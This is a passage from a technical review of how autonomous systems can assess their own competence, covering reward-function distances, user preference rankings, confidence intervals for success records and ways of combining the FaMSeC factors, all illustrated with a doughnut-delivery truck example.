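Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the distance between two lists of rewards is a poor guide to behaviour, so we can't reliably check correctness by measuring how far the truck's rewards are from the ones the user wants. The truck's rewards of −100, −1,000 and +1,000 are 1,418 points from the same rewards doubled, although both lead to the same driving. If the designer divides the rewards by a thousand, they are only 2.8 points from their negatives, which would reward capture and penalise delivery.

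Like a change of scale, potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. It adds bonuses for progress, which designers often use to help a solver. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as a higher number for junctions nearer the destination, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except at the start and the end. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, every policy from the same start gains or loses the same amount.

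### Distances that ignore harmless differences

An invariant reward distance gives the same result whatever the scale or shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first removes any shaping by converting each reward function R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

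Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. Any potential added to s or s′ appears once in R and once, with the opposite sign, in the averages, so it cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, which removes the effect of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

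In a one-step version of the fork, the truck can take the long road, take the short road or cancel the run. These options are worth 420, 230 and 0 points in the truck's scoring, and 57, 70 and 0 doughnuts to the owner. With equal weight on each option, the correlation between the two sets of values is 0.80 and the distance is 0.32. Most of the agreement comes from cancellation coming last in both rankings, which has no bearing on the choice of road. The truck would still choose the long road when the owner prefers the short one, so a fairly small distance does not rule out a wrong decision.

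Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward lost by optimising the wrong function, but the bound can be very loose. It is proportional to a factor K, which accounts for transitions that are more common under the best policies than in the chosen distribution. With a uniform distribution, K can reach 20 million on the truck's larger road network. EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a jump across town. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function may be inaccurate on these because its training data contained nothing similar.

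Skalse and colleagues' alternative, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), accounts for the transition probabilities. Its distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. For example, it treats a 1,000-point penalty for capture on a road with a 30 per cent risk of capture as equivalent to a 300-point penalty for entering that road. If the real risk is 10 per cent, the two penalties are no longer equivalent, so a STARC distance calculated with the wrong transition probabilities can be wrong too.

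In small random MDPs, Skalse and colleagues found that a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the reward lost, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Their proofs assume finitely many states and actions. When they estimated the distance by sampling in a continuous robot-arm task, it was about 0.9 between two equivalent reward functions, where it should have been zero, and 1.7 between exactly opposite ones. The estimates ranked the reward functions correctly, but their absolute values meant little.

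Computing either distance requires the user's true reward function, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. If the owner could write it down, the designer would use it directly. Both distances also compare rewards over the same states and actions, so they can measure only correctness.

### Asking the user to rank runs

Users can often say which of two runs they prefer even if they can't write a reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such answers into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient:

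σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the user's ranking and the reward ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the user's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

At the fork, the owner prefers a delivery by the short road to one by the long road, and either to a capture. The rewards for these runs are 800, 500 and −1,100, in the same order as the owner's preferences, so the score is a perfect 1, but the truck still takes the wrong road. The disagreement appears only when the owner compares the risks of the two roads, with a 70 per cent chance of delivering 100 doughnuts on one and a 95 per cent chance of delivering 60 on the other. Adding that comparison lowers the score to 0.5. The coefficient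 can include comparisons of this kind, but people find them harder than choosing between two videos.

Ranking also takes a lot of work. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), an expert judged 148 pairs of clips of a simulated lunar lander. Eleven practitioners then saw 15 of the pairs and tuned eight reward weights to match the expert's preferences. Rewards tuned by the six who saw the trajectory alignment coefficient led to a landing on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the five who did not see it. The standard errors were nearly 20 percentage points in each group, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

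The study assumed that the eight features could express what the expert wanted, so it did not test coverage. Simulated clips can also hide a coverage problem, because an owner watching a dot move across a map would not see a crushed doughnut.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain people's behavior. The user has little to do if a log of good driving already exists, but many different reward functions can explain the same log.

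Suppose the owner drives the truck for a week and always takes the short road to protect the doughnuts. If the designer keeps the rewards for delivery and capture and fits only the penalty per time step, any penalty above about 161 points explains the owner's choice. Because the model has no variable for damage to the doughnuts, the system would wrongly conclude that the owner is in a hurry. In a town with smooth roads, it would take unnecessary risks with the gang to save time.

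Watching the system's own behaviour has a similar weakness. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, then goes to C, the user's least favourite state. For the truck, A could be the shop, B the depot and C the roadside. A year of good deliveries would not show where the truck will go when the bridge to the shop closes.

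### Restating the task for confirmation

A system can also describe the task back to the user before it starts. This has become more important now that language models translate ordinary instructions into formal specifications. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot whose planner produces behaviour that satisfies the translated specification, so someone still has to check that the translation matches what the user meant.

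A planner may be able to solve a specification that misstates the task the user meant. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had language models translate task descriptions into problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input language for many planners. The pipeline accepted a problem only if it was well formed, a planner could solve it, a separate program validated the plan, and a language model judged it faithful to the description. Acceptance rates were often high, including with recent models, but the accepted problems matched the reference versions much less consistently. Some mismatches may be harmless, because the same task can have more than one valid formulation.

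Published success rates vary widely with the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites semantic accuracy of 25 to 34 per cent on Planetarium, a PDDL benchmark from 2024. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports over 92 per cent for all six models tested on goals written by video game testers. Those models translated only the goals, which is easier than writing a whole problem.

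*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) automates the restatement. One language model puts the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original request, so the request can't influence its reading. A second model compares the restatement with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification called for removing the last. A program that removed the last element passed formal verification, but the comparison exposed the error.

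On specifications in the programming language Dafny, the method caught 94.5 per cent of the faulty ones and accepted 91.7 per cent of the faithful ones. If one specification in twenty were faulty, about 63 per cent of the method's alarms would be false. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only prompts a question to the user. The restatement also helped less with stronger judges. In a variant where the judge also saw the specification, the strongest judge performed about equally well without the restatement.

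Other methods check a formal specification by comparing it with a second translation of the same request or by testing it. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has a model formalise a request separately in two very different languages, and accepts the result only if a solver proves the versions equivalent. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, 2026) divides a request into requirements and generates tests for each, so a failed test shows which clause needs repair.

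All these methods judge the system's task by the user's request. If the owner asks only for a quick delivery that avoids the gang, a faithful restatement will mention speed and the gang, and the owner may well approve it without thinking of potholes. Two independent translations will also agree, since both follow a request that omits potholes.

More detailed instructions don't necessarily help. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, note that people who program robots step by step tend to specify too much. A nurse might tell a robot to take medication to room 1201, and the robot would go there even if it passed the patient in the corridor. Li and Porfirio's interface removes steps that later steps imply, then asks whether the user cares about each remaining action or only its result. This can uncover the purpose behind an instruction, but it takes the user's time and covers only the actions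 the user thought to include.

### Why coverage has no accepted measure

Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for measuring coverage, but they list properties a measure should have. The score should rise when a designer adds a relevant state variable and fall when the designer removes one. It should stay the same when two models describe the task equally well in different ways, for example with numbered junctions or map coordinates. Counting variables would fail this test and would also raise the score for irrelevant detail. The researchers speculate that language models could help draw out users' goals. Such a model might well ask whether the doughnuts' condition matters, but nobody has a complete list of concerns to score its questions against.

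The system can't tell from its own records whether it is solving the task the user meant. If a careful run and a rough run leave identical records, any score calculated from those records will be the same for both. Model validity tests can sometimes detect a missing variable, such as rain that slows the truck, because it affects the movements the model predicts, but crushed doughnuts don't change anything the truck records. Israelsen and colleagues write that a system can "only detect whatever it is designed to look for".

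Evidence of a coverage problem therefore has to come from outside the model. A depot could find pairs of real deliveries with identical records and ask the owner to inspect the doughnuts from each. A clear preference within any pair would show that the model leaves out something the owner cares about. Finding no preference would be weaker evidence that nothing is missing. If the owner saw no difference in 20 randomly chosen pairs, up to 14 per cent of all such pairs could still differ in a way that matters, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

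## Past performance: what a record of earlier tasks can show

The outcomes of real deliveries are evidence from outside the planner's model. FaMSeC's past performance factor (I_H) uses them to measure how well the truck's model and solver have worked together, whereas the model validity and solver quality factors measure each separately. I_H can also use evidence from related tasks and other systems. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the gang might save fuel by giving up each chase after a fixed number of steps, instead of waiting in ambush. The truck's model includes neither behavior, but the truck, or another company's trucks, may have encountered them while delivering other goods.

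The factor has no formula yet. It should be low both on a first run and after failures, so a single low number would not show whether the truck had failed before or had no record. A success rate with an interval distinguishes the two cases. The interval for the truck's success rate is 0 to 100 per cent with no runs, and 0 to 28 per cent after ten failures in ten runs.

### The success rate and its interval

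Suppose that every run has the same probability f of failing and that no run affects another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − f)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record, or the number of clean runs needed to rule out a given rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

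n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

If a delivery truck completes thirty runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 per cent at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure, or about ten months at one delivery a day. The 95 per cent confidence means that a truck with a failure rate above 9.5 per cent would complete thirty runs without a failure less than one time in twenty. The probability that this truck's failure rate is below 9.5 per cent is a different quantity, because it also depends on what was known beforehand.

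Most records include some failures. A common choice for these is the Wilson interval, which for an observed success rate p̂ in n runs is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the results for ten trials, a typical number in robotics. Seven successes give an interval of 40 to 89 per cent, and even ten out of ten give 72 to 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) and *RoboLab* (2026) both suggest about 100 trials per task, which brings the margin of error down to ten percentage points.

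Comparing two rates takes more runs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 trials of each policy. At the fork described earlier, where the rates are 95 and 70 per cent, about 33 runs on each road would be enough, but the truck would lose about ten loads on the short road. *Physical AI* also describes a sequential test, which lets engineers check the results as they come in and stop as soon as the evidence is clear. This saves up to 32 per cent of the trials. An ordinary interval does not account for repeated checking.

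The assumption that runs are independent often fails too. If the truck makes ten runs a day, the same weather and gang tactics affect all ten. With a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes on the same day, 300 runs provide about as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 107 independent ones. A record of 300 runs without a failure would then support a failure rate below 2.8 per cent, rather than below 1 per cent.

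### The limits of testing

Software that can kill people has to meet very high reliability standards. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that an airliner suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. It shows that, for an observer with no prior opinion, software that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years. Similar reasoning for separate runs gives a truck that has made thirty deliveries without a failure a 31 in 32 chance of completing the next one, but only a 31 in 61 chance of completing thirty more in a row.

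*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula for clean records to driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than people, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before releasing the cars.

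Fleets have since grown. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's robotaxis have covered 271 million miles without a driver. That is close to the 275 million required if there have been no deaths, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. That makes about 64 Waymo crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25 per cent, so chance cannot explain the gap. These figures are consistent with Kalra and Paddock, because Waymo collected much of this evidence while carrying passengers.

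### Adding prior knowledge

Engineers usually know something about a system before its first run. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate that the results update. For robot trials, *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely. With this prior, thirty clean runs leave a 5 per cent chance that the failure rate is above 9.2 per cent, almost the same limit as before. A confident prior has much more influence. If the designer's opinion counts as 98 earlier successes, the limit is 3.0 per cent before the truck has moved, and thirty clean runs lower it only to 2.3 per cent.

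Few people could justify a complete distribution of this kind. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states one belief, for instance 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable conclusion. If no run fails, the worst prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at 0.1 per cent and the remaining 10 per cent just above the limit the assessor wants to prove, where a clean record is least likely to expose a bad truck. With θ for the prior confidence, ε for the rate it refers to and p for the limit, the confidence after n clean runs is at least

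θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table shows how many runs the truck would need for 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. The last column also assumes that every truck has a failure rate of at least 1 in 10,000 runs.

| Method | Runs needed with no capture | Runs needed with one capture |
|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 299 | 473 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in 0.1% | 83 | 539 |
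| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence in 0.1% | 569 | 981 |

A strong prior greatly reduces the testing needed, as long as nothing goes wrong. After one capture, the worst prior is one in which a good truck almost never fails, so the capture counts heavily against the belief that this truck is good. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for driverless cars. To show that it is as safe as human drivers, measured by deaths, a car needs 69 million miles without a death if the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that it is a hundred times safer, but 476 million if the assessor is only 10 per cent confident. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to runs that may not be independent.

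The prior confidence needs a sound basis, such as checks on a simple emergency braking system or the history of similar vehicles. Zhao and colleagues also accept evidence from simulations. For the truck, using the planner's own simulations would be risky, because errors in the planner's model would then affect the one score that is supposed to be independent of them.

### Which earlier tasks count

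The formulas treat all runs as alike, but a truck's deliveries differ in weather, route and the gang's position. Suppose the truck has succeeded in 190 of 200 deliveries, and tomorrow it will be wet and the gang will be near the bridge.

| Runs counted as similar | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deliveries | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91–97% |
| Wet days | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71–93% |
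| Wet days with the gang near the bridge | 6 of 8 | 75% | 41–93% |

Each row correctly summarizes its runs. The last row matches tomorrow's conditions best, but eight runs are too few to tell whether the truck is more likely to fail than succeed. The evaluator should set the rule for matching before seeing the outcomes, as with the minimum result z*.

Weighting is a compromise that uses every run but counts the closest ones more. If the eight closest runs count fully, the other wet days count half and the dry days a tenth, the weighted success rate is 89 per cent. If the dry days count only a fiftieth, it is 85 per cent. The result therefore depends on the weights, and there is no obvious way to choose them. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no convincing measure of similarity existed for software, and that nobody knew how to compare the demands of two operating environments.

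A system can learn some of these distinctions from its record. In *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a 2023 doctoral thesis, a robot learns from human feedback where it can act alone. If people sometimes approve an action and sometimes reject it in situations that look the same to the robot, the robot refines its description of those situations to tell them apart. A truck could do the same with a dispatcher's approvals if its data include the feature that matters to the dispatcher.

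### Updates and changing conditions

A software update can make the old record irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be running the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Successful fixes also bring diminishing returns, because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. In one command and control system they examined, testing time had reached 22 times the mean time to failure by the 40th failure and 70 times by the 130th.

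One reply is to give recent runs more weight. Suppose each run loses 2 per cent of its weight with every later run. The total weight can never exceed the equivalent of 1/0.02 = 50 runs, so even the record of a truck that never fails cannot show a failure rate below 5.8 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent, each run would have to lose no more than about a third of a per cent of its weight with every later run, and the metric would then respond slowly to changes in reliability.

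Zhao and colleagues ask how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. At 99 per cent confidence it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had a direct reason to trust the old version but has only a comparison for the new one. Beyond a certain point, more miles without a death on the old version raise the requirement for the new one, because the better the old version looks, the more likely it is that the new one is worse. The same calculation applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city.

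### Pooling across a fleet

If a hundred trucks each complete thirty runs without failure, and the trucks and their conditions are alike, the 3,000 runs together support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. If the trucks differ, the pooled rate can be wrong for an individual truck. Suppose nine trucks in a fleet of ten succeed on all thirty runs and the tenth, which has a faulty sensor, succeeds on 18. The pooled success rate is 96 per cent, with an interval of 93 to 98 per cent, and the faulty truck's rate of 60 per cent is far outside that interval.

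A better method, partial pooling, uses the fleet's average as a prior for each truck. If that prior counts as 20 runs, the estimate for the faulty truck is (18 + 19.2)/(30 + 20), or 74 per cent. This is still too high, because trucks that differ so much need a weaker prior. A prior that counts as two runs gives 62 per cent. A truck with no record gets the fleet's average as its first estimate, though with wide uncertainty.

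The same problem arises between places. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that a system with a good overall crash rate can do worse in one city. A larger fleet doesn't help with faults that all its trucks share. If they run the same software and have driven only on dry days, 3,000 clean runs are little evidence of how they will perform in rain. A fleet is most useful for sharing warnings, so that if one truck is ambushed, the others can be alerted before they take the same road.

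### Tasks that leave no outcome

If an autonomous truck refuses tasks when its confidence is low, its record will overstate its reliability across all the tasks it is asked to do. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests, of which 800 are easy, with a 95 per cent chance of success, and 200 are hard, with a 50 per cent chance. It accepts only the easy ones and succeeds 760 times, a success rate of 95 per cent. If the dispatcher then orders it to accept everything, its success rate on a similar mix of requests will fall to about 86 per cent.

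The record also can't show whether the truck was right to refuse the hard tasks. If those tasks had a 90 per cent chance of success, the record would be the same, but the truck would be refusing work it could probably complete. Without assumptions about the refused tasks, the success rate over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 76 to 96 per cent.

To estimate the truck's success rate over all requests, the depot could send it on a random tenth of the tasks it would otherwise refuse. If 10 of those 20 runs succeed, each success represents ten requests, and the estimated rate is (760 + 100)/1,000, or 86 per cent, give or take about four points. The ten failed runs would lose their loads. Sending the truck empty would avoid those losses, but the gang might not chase an empty truck, which would make the estimate too high.

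Human intervention leaves a similar gap in the record. Kalra and Paddock note that test vehicles almost always carried operators ready to take over, and that developers could analyse afterwards what the car would have done. When an operator took over, the car's own outcome is therefore a prediction. Counting every takeover as a failure would understate the system's reliability, and leaving takeovers out would overstate it.

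### Near misses

Success counts also don't measure how close the truck came to failing. Suppose two trucks each complete 30 deliveries, and the gang comes within one intersection of the first truck on 12 runs but never gets that close to the second. Both trucks have the same success rate and the same upper limit of 9.5 per cent on their failure rate.

Records from a larger fleet can help to tell the two trucks apart. If one in ten of the fleet's close encounters ends in capture, and captures happen only after a close encounter, the first truck's capture rate is about 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 per cent, with an interval of 2.5 to 5.8 per cent. The second truck's is below 1 per cent. These estimates hold only if both trucks are about as good at escaping as the rest of the fleet. The first truck might have many close encounters but be unusually good at escaping from them, and twelve escapes in twelve encounters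 are too few to tell.

Graded scores are another way to use this information. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test that compares robot policies using such scores, and reports that they can reduce the number of trials needed. However, a high average score does not imply a high success rate. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) give a robot arm 0.75 for grasping an object but failing to release it in the right place. An arm that did this every time would average 0.75 without ever completing the task.

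### A few real runs and many simulated ones

Simulated runs are cheap but may be biased, and real runs are accurate but scarce. Badithela and colleagues combine them in a method called SureSim. They run some tasks both in reality and in a simulator set up to match, run many more in the simulator alone, and correct the simulated average by the difference they find in the pairs:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

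Suppose the gang is waiting in ambush on the long road, and the truck completes 42 of 60 real deliveries there (70 per cent). The simulator, which doesn't include the ambush, gives 57 successes on the same 60 tasks (95 per cent) and a 95 per cent success rate on 2,000 others. The correction is 70 − 95 = −25 points. Applying it to the simulator's rate on the 2,000 tasks gives an estimate of 70 per cent, the same as from the real runs alone.

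The simulator makes the estimate more precise only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real results do. If simulated captures are unrelated to real ones, the variance of the differences is 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.26, compared with 0.21 for the real results, so the simulator makes the estimate less precise. This could easily happen because chance plays a large part in a chase. Badithela and colleagues reduce the effect of chance by averaging many simulated attempts for each real one.

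The method was tested on a robot arm that moved toy kitchen items, using 60 pairs of real and simulated scores. It reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 per cent when the scores had a correlation of 0.72, by more than 20 per cent at 0.59, and not at all when the correlation was near zero. These savings are modest, and they depend on the real trials being a random sample of the tasks that matter, so sixty deliveries from before the ambush would not correct the simulator's errors about the ambush.

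### When the record should override the model

Israelsen and colleagues suggest that past performance could override solver quality and model validity, which depend more on the model's predictions, but they do not say when it should. A reasonable rule is to use the record when the model's forecast clearly conflicts with recent runs of the current software on similar tasks.

In the ambush example, the model forecasts captures on 5 per cent of runs, but the true rate is 30 per cent. Ten runs will produce about three captures. If the forecast were right, three or more captures in ten runs would happen only 1.2 per cent of the time, so the depot should stop relying on the forecast. The depot would not see the problem in the truck's lifetime record. If the truck had 190 successes in 200 runs before the ambush, three captures in the next ten would leave its success rate at 94 per cent, close to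 the forecast. A depot that checks every block of ten runs still has a 21 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 200 runs, which is tolerable if an alarm only prompts the dispatcher to investigate.

Showing that a forecast is too pessimistic takes much longer. If the gang starts giving up its chases, the truck may complete thirty deliveries in a row, but it would have a 21 per cent chance of doing so even if the forecast of 5 per cent were right. Ruling out that forecast takes 59 successful deliveries in a row. The difference suits the bakery, because a capture harms it more than a cancelled run does.

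A clean record should not override a warning about rare disasters. If the model predicts a serious crash once in 5,000 runs, 200 runs without one are almost no evidence against that prediction. If the truck has no similar runs, the dispatcher can rely only on the model's forecast.

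## How the factors depend on each other and how to combine them

Researchers have mostly studied the factors one at a time, assuming the others are ideal. That assumption rarely holds for a working truck, and when one factor falls short, the scores for the others no longer mean the same thing.

### The chain of conditions

Israelsen and Ahmed describe the factors as "upstream" and "downstream". The user's request becomes an MDP, the solver turns the MDP into a policy, and simulated runs of that policy produce the predicted results. An error at any stage affects the later ones. Outcome assessment therefore shows how hard a task is only if the solver found a good policy. Outcome assessment and solver quality describe the real roads only if the model is valid. Outcome assessment, solver quality and model validity are useful to the bakery's owner only if the MDP represents the task the owner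 had in mind.

The dependence is one-way. A low outcome score is no reason to doubt the solver quality score, because an excellent solver can be given a road network where success is impossible.

Past performance is partly separate from this chain, because a recorded capture doesn't show whether the model or the solver was at fault. The record also depends on intent alignment, since someone has to decide what counts as a success.

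### When the solver is at fault

Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with the easiest of their three road networks. The truck's outcome score there was high when the solver had converged on a policy, but when it had not, every simulated run ended below zero and the score fell to −1. The truck also scored −1 in the hardest network, where no policy could have delivered the doughnuts.

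Both scores of −1 are correct, and a dispatcher should cancel both runs. But more computing time would make the delivery viable only in the easy network. Israelsen and colleagues therefore want systems to report solver quality alongside outcome assessment.

They go too far when they also write that outcome assessment can be trusted only when solver quality is good. The simulated runs follow the policy the truck will use, so even with a poor solver they forecast its results correctly, as long as the model is right. A poor solver only undermines conclusions about the task. In their 2018 comparison with an athlete, Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a weak player may also misjudge the chances of winning. That could happen to a planner that reports its solver's own value estimates, but not to one that simulates the finished policy. The exception is tree search, where engineers who shorten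 the search to speed up the simulations will be scoring a different policy from the one the truck uses.

Low solver quality alone is therefore not a reason to cancel a run. If the outcome score is high, the plan already meets the standard, even if a better one exists.

### When the model is at fault

An error in the model is more dangerous because it can raise both scores. Suppose again that the gang waits in ambush on the long road and catches the truck there three times in ten, while the truck's model still puts the chance of capture at one in twenty. The table compares a thorough search, which sends the truck down the long road, with a shallow search, which sends it down the short one. The minimum result is zero points, and the reference for solver quality is an optimal solver that uses the same model as the truck.

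| | Thorough search, long road | Shallow search, short road |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment in the truck's model | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Solver quality in the truck's model | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Outcome assessment with the true risks | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Average reward with the true risks | 20 | 230 |

Both scores are higher for the truck that does worse. The thorough search found the best policy for a wrong model, and the shallow search avoided the ambush by accident. The thorough search would score 0.90 for solver quality instead of 1 if the reference solver accounted for the ambush.

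*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), which presents a framework for testing robot arms before deployment, reports a case of results that held in only one simulator. Kim trained Nvidia's robot-control model GR00T N1.6 further on tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, and it then completed 97.65 per cent of the benchmark's test tasks. In a second simulator, with different rendering, physics and objects, the same model completed none of 68 industrial scenarios, although a simple scripted controller completed all of them. Any number of scores calculated from runs in the first simulator could all have indicated that the robot was competent.

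### Whether the factors check one another

Israelsen and colleagues regard the chain as a safeguard, because a low score on an upstream factor gives an evaluator reason to doubt a high outcome assessment. The safeguard works when the upstream factor uses evidence that the downstream one did not. Model validity meets that condition if it draws on a log of real deliveries, but solver quality does not, because the trusted solver plans with the same model the truck uses.

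Real evidence can also fail to expose the fault in time. A depot that raises an alarm after three captures in ten runs has a 38 per cent chance of missing the ambush in the first ten runs.

The safeguard is also weakest for the upstream factors, where it matters most. The two factors with worked formulas are both downstream, so a system that reports only those two has no check on its model or its understanding of the task.

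Israelsen and colleagues' other safeguard is that the evaluator sets the standard. But a standard in reward points means something different whenever the designer changes the rewards. If the designer raises the reward for delivery from 1,000 to 2,000 points and the minimum stays at zero, the truck still takes the long road, but its outcome score in the model rises from 0.79 to 0.93. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that rewards can accidentally favour a standard in this way, and that the two safeguards give only limited protection. Since the data still come largely from the system's own version of the task, agreement between scores from the same model is not independent confirmation.

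### Why multiplying the scores is unjustified

The factors' raw scores are not probabilities, so they are unsuitable for multiplying together as if each factor were an independent requirement. Solver quality runs up to 2, so multiplying by it could raise an outcome score of 0.5 to almost 1 when the solver far outperforms a weak reference. If a designer rescaled both scores to run from −1 to 1, two bad scores of −0.5 would multiply to a good score of 0.25.

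Converting the scores to probabilities does not solve the problem. Suppose the truck has a 95 per cent chance of delivery if its model is right, and the model has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The product is 76 per cent, but that is the chance of delivery only if a wrong model always leads to capture. If the truck still delivers 70 per cent of the time when the model is wrong, its chance of delivery is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 90 per cent.

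Independence is also a poor assumption. If two factors are each sound with probability 0.9, independence implies that both are sound 81 per cent of the time. The true figure could be anywhere from 80 per cent, if the faults never coincide, to 90 per cent, if they always do. With five such factors the range is 50 to 90 per cent, and independence gives 59. FaMSeC's factors share several causes. Outcome assessment and solver quality can use the same batch of simulated runs, so a batch that happens to contain no crashes raises both. A finer model can raise model validity but lower solver quality, because the problem becomes harder to solve.

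Multiplication is sound when each term is conditional on the one before. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses such a product to score the safety of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks such as managing databases. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. Because severity is averaged only over tasks with a violation, the product is the expected harm per task, without assuming independence. FaMSeC's outcome assessment is already conditional on a valid model, but the framework doesn't provide the probability that the model is valid or the success rate if it isn't.

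### A list or a minimum

The simplest summary is a list of the scores, which Israelsen and colleagues used in 2018. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also keeps its measures separate. They are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, plus recoverability and governability for systems that act on their surroundings or retain memory. A list keeps the likely cause of a problem visible and can mark a score as "unknown". However, the dispatcher has to work out that an outcome score of 0.79 means little when the model validity score is poor, and people differ in how well they do this.

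Israelsen and colleagues also suggest reporting the lowest of the five scores, reasoning that one serious weakness can make a system incompetent whatever its strengths. This requires comparable scales, but outcome assessment is neutral at 0 and solver quality at 1. Israelsen and Ahmed allow the scales to differ as long as it is clear which direction means more confidence. That is enough when the scores are listed separately, but not when they are compared to find the lowest, as the table shows.

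| Outcome assessment | Solver quality | Raw minimum | Minimum after subtracting 1 from solver quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

In the top row, the solver is much worse than its reference, but the raw minimum is the mildly positive outcome score. In the middle row, the solver is very poor, but the raw minimum is neutral. Subtracting 1 from solver quality puts both neutral points at 0 and corrects these two cases, but in the bottom row it gives a neutral summary to a truck with an optimal policy and a good outcome score. Since a solver can hardly do better than an optimal reference, almost no truck with such a reference could get a positive summary.

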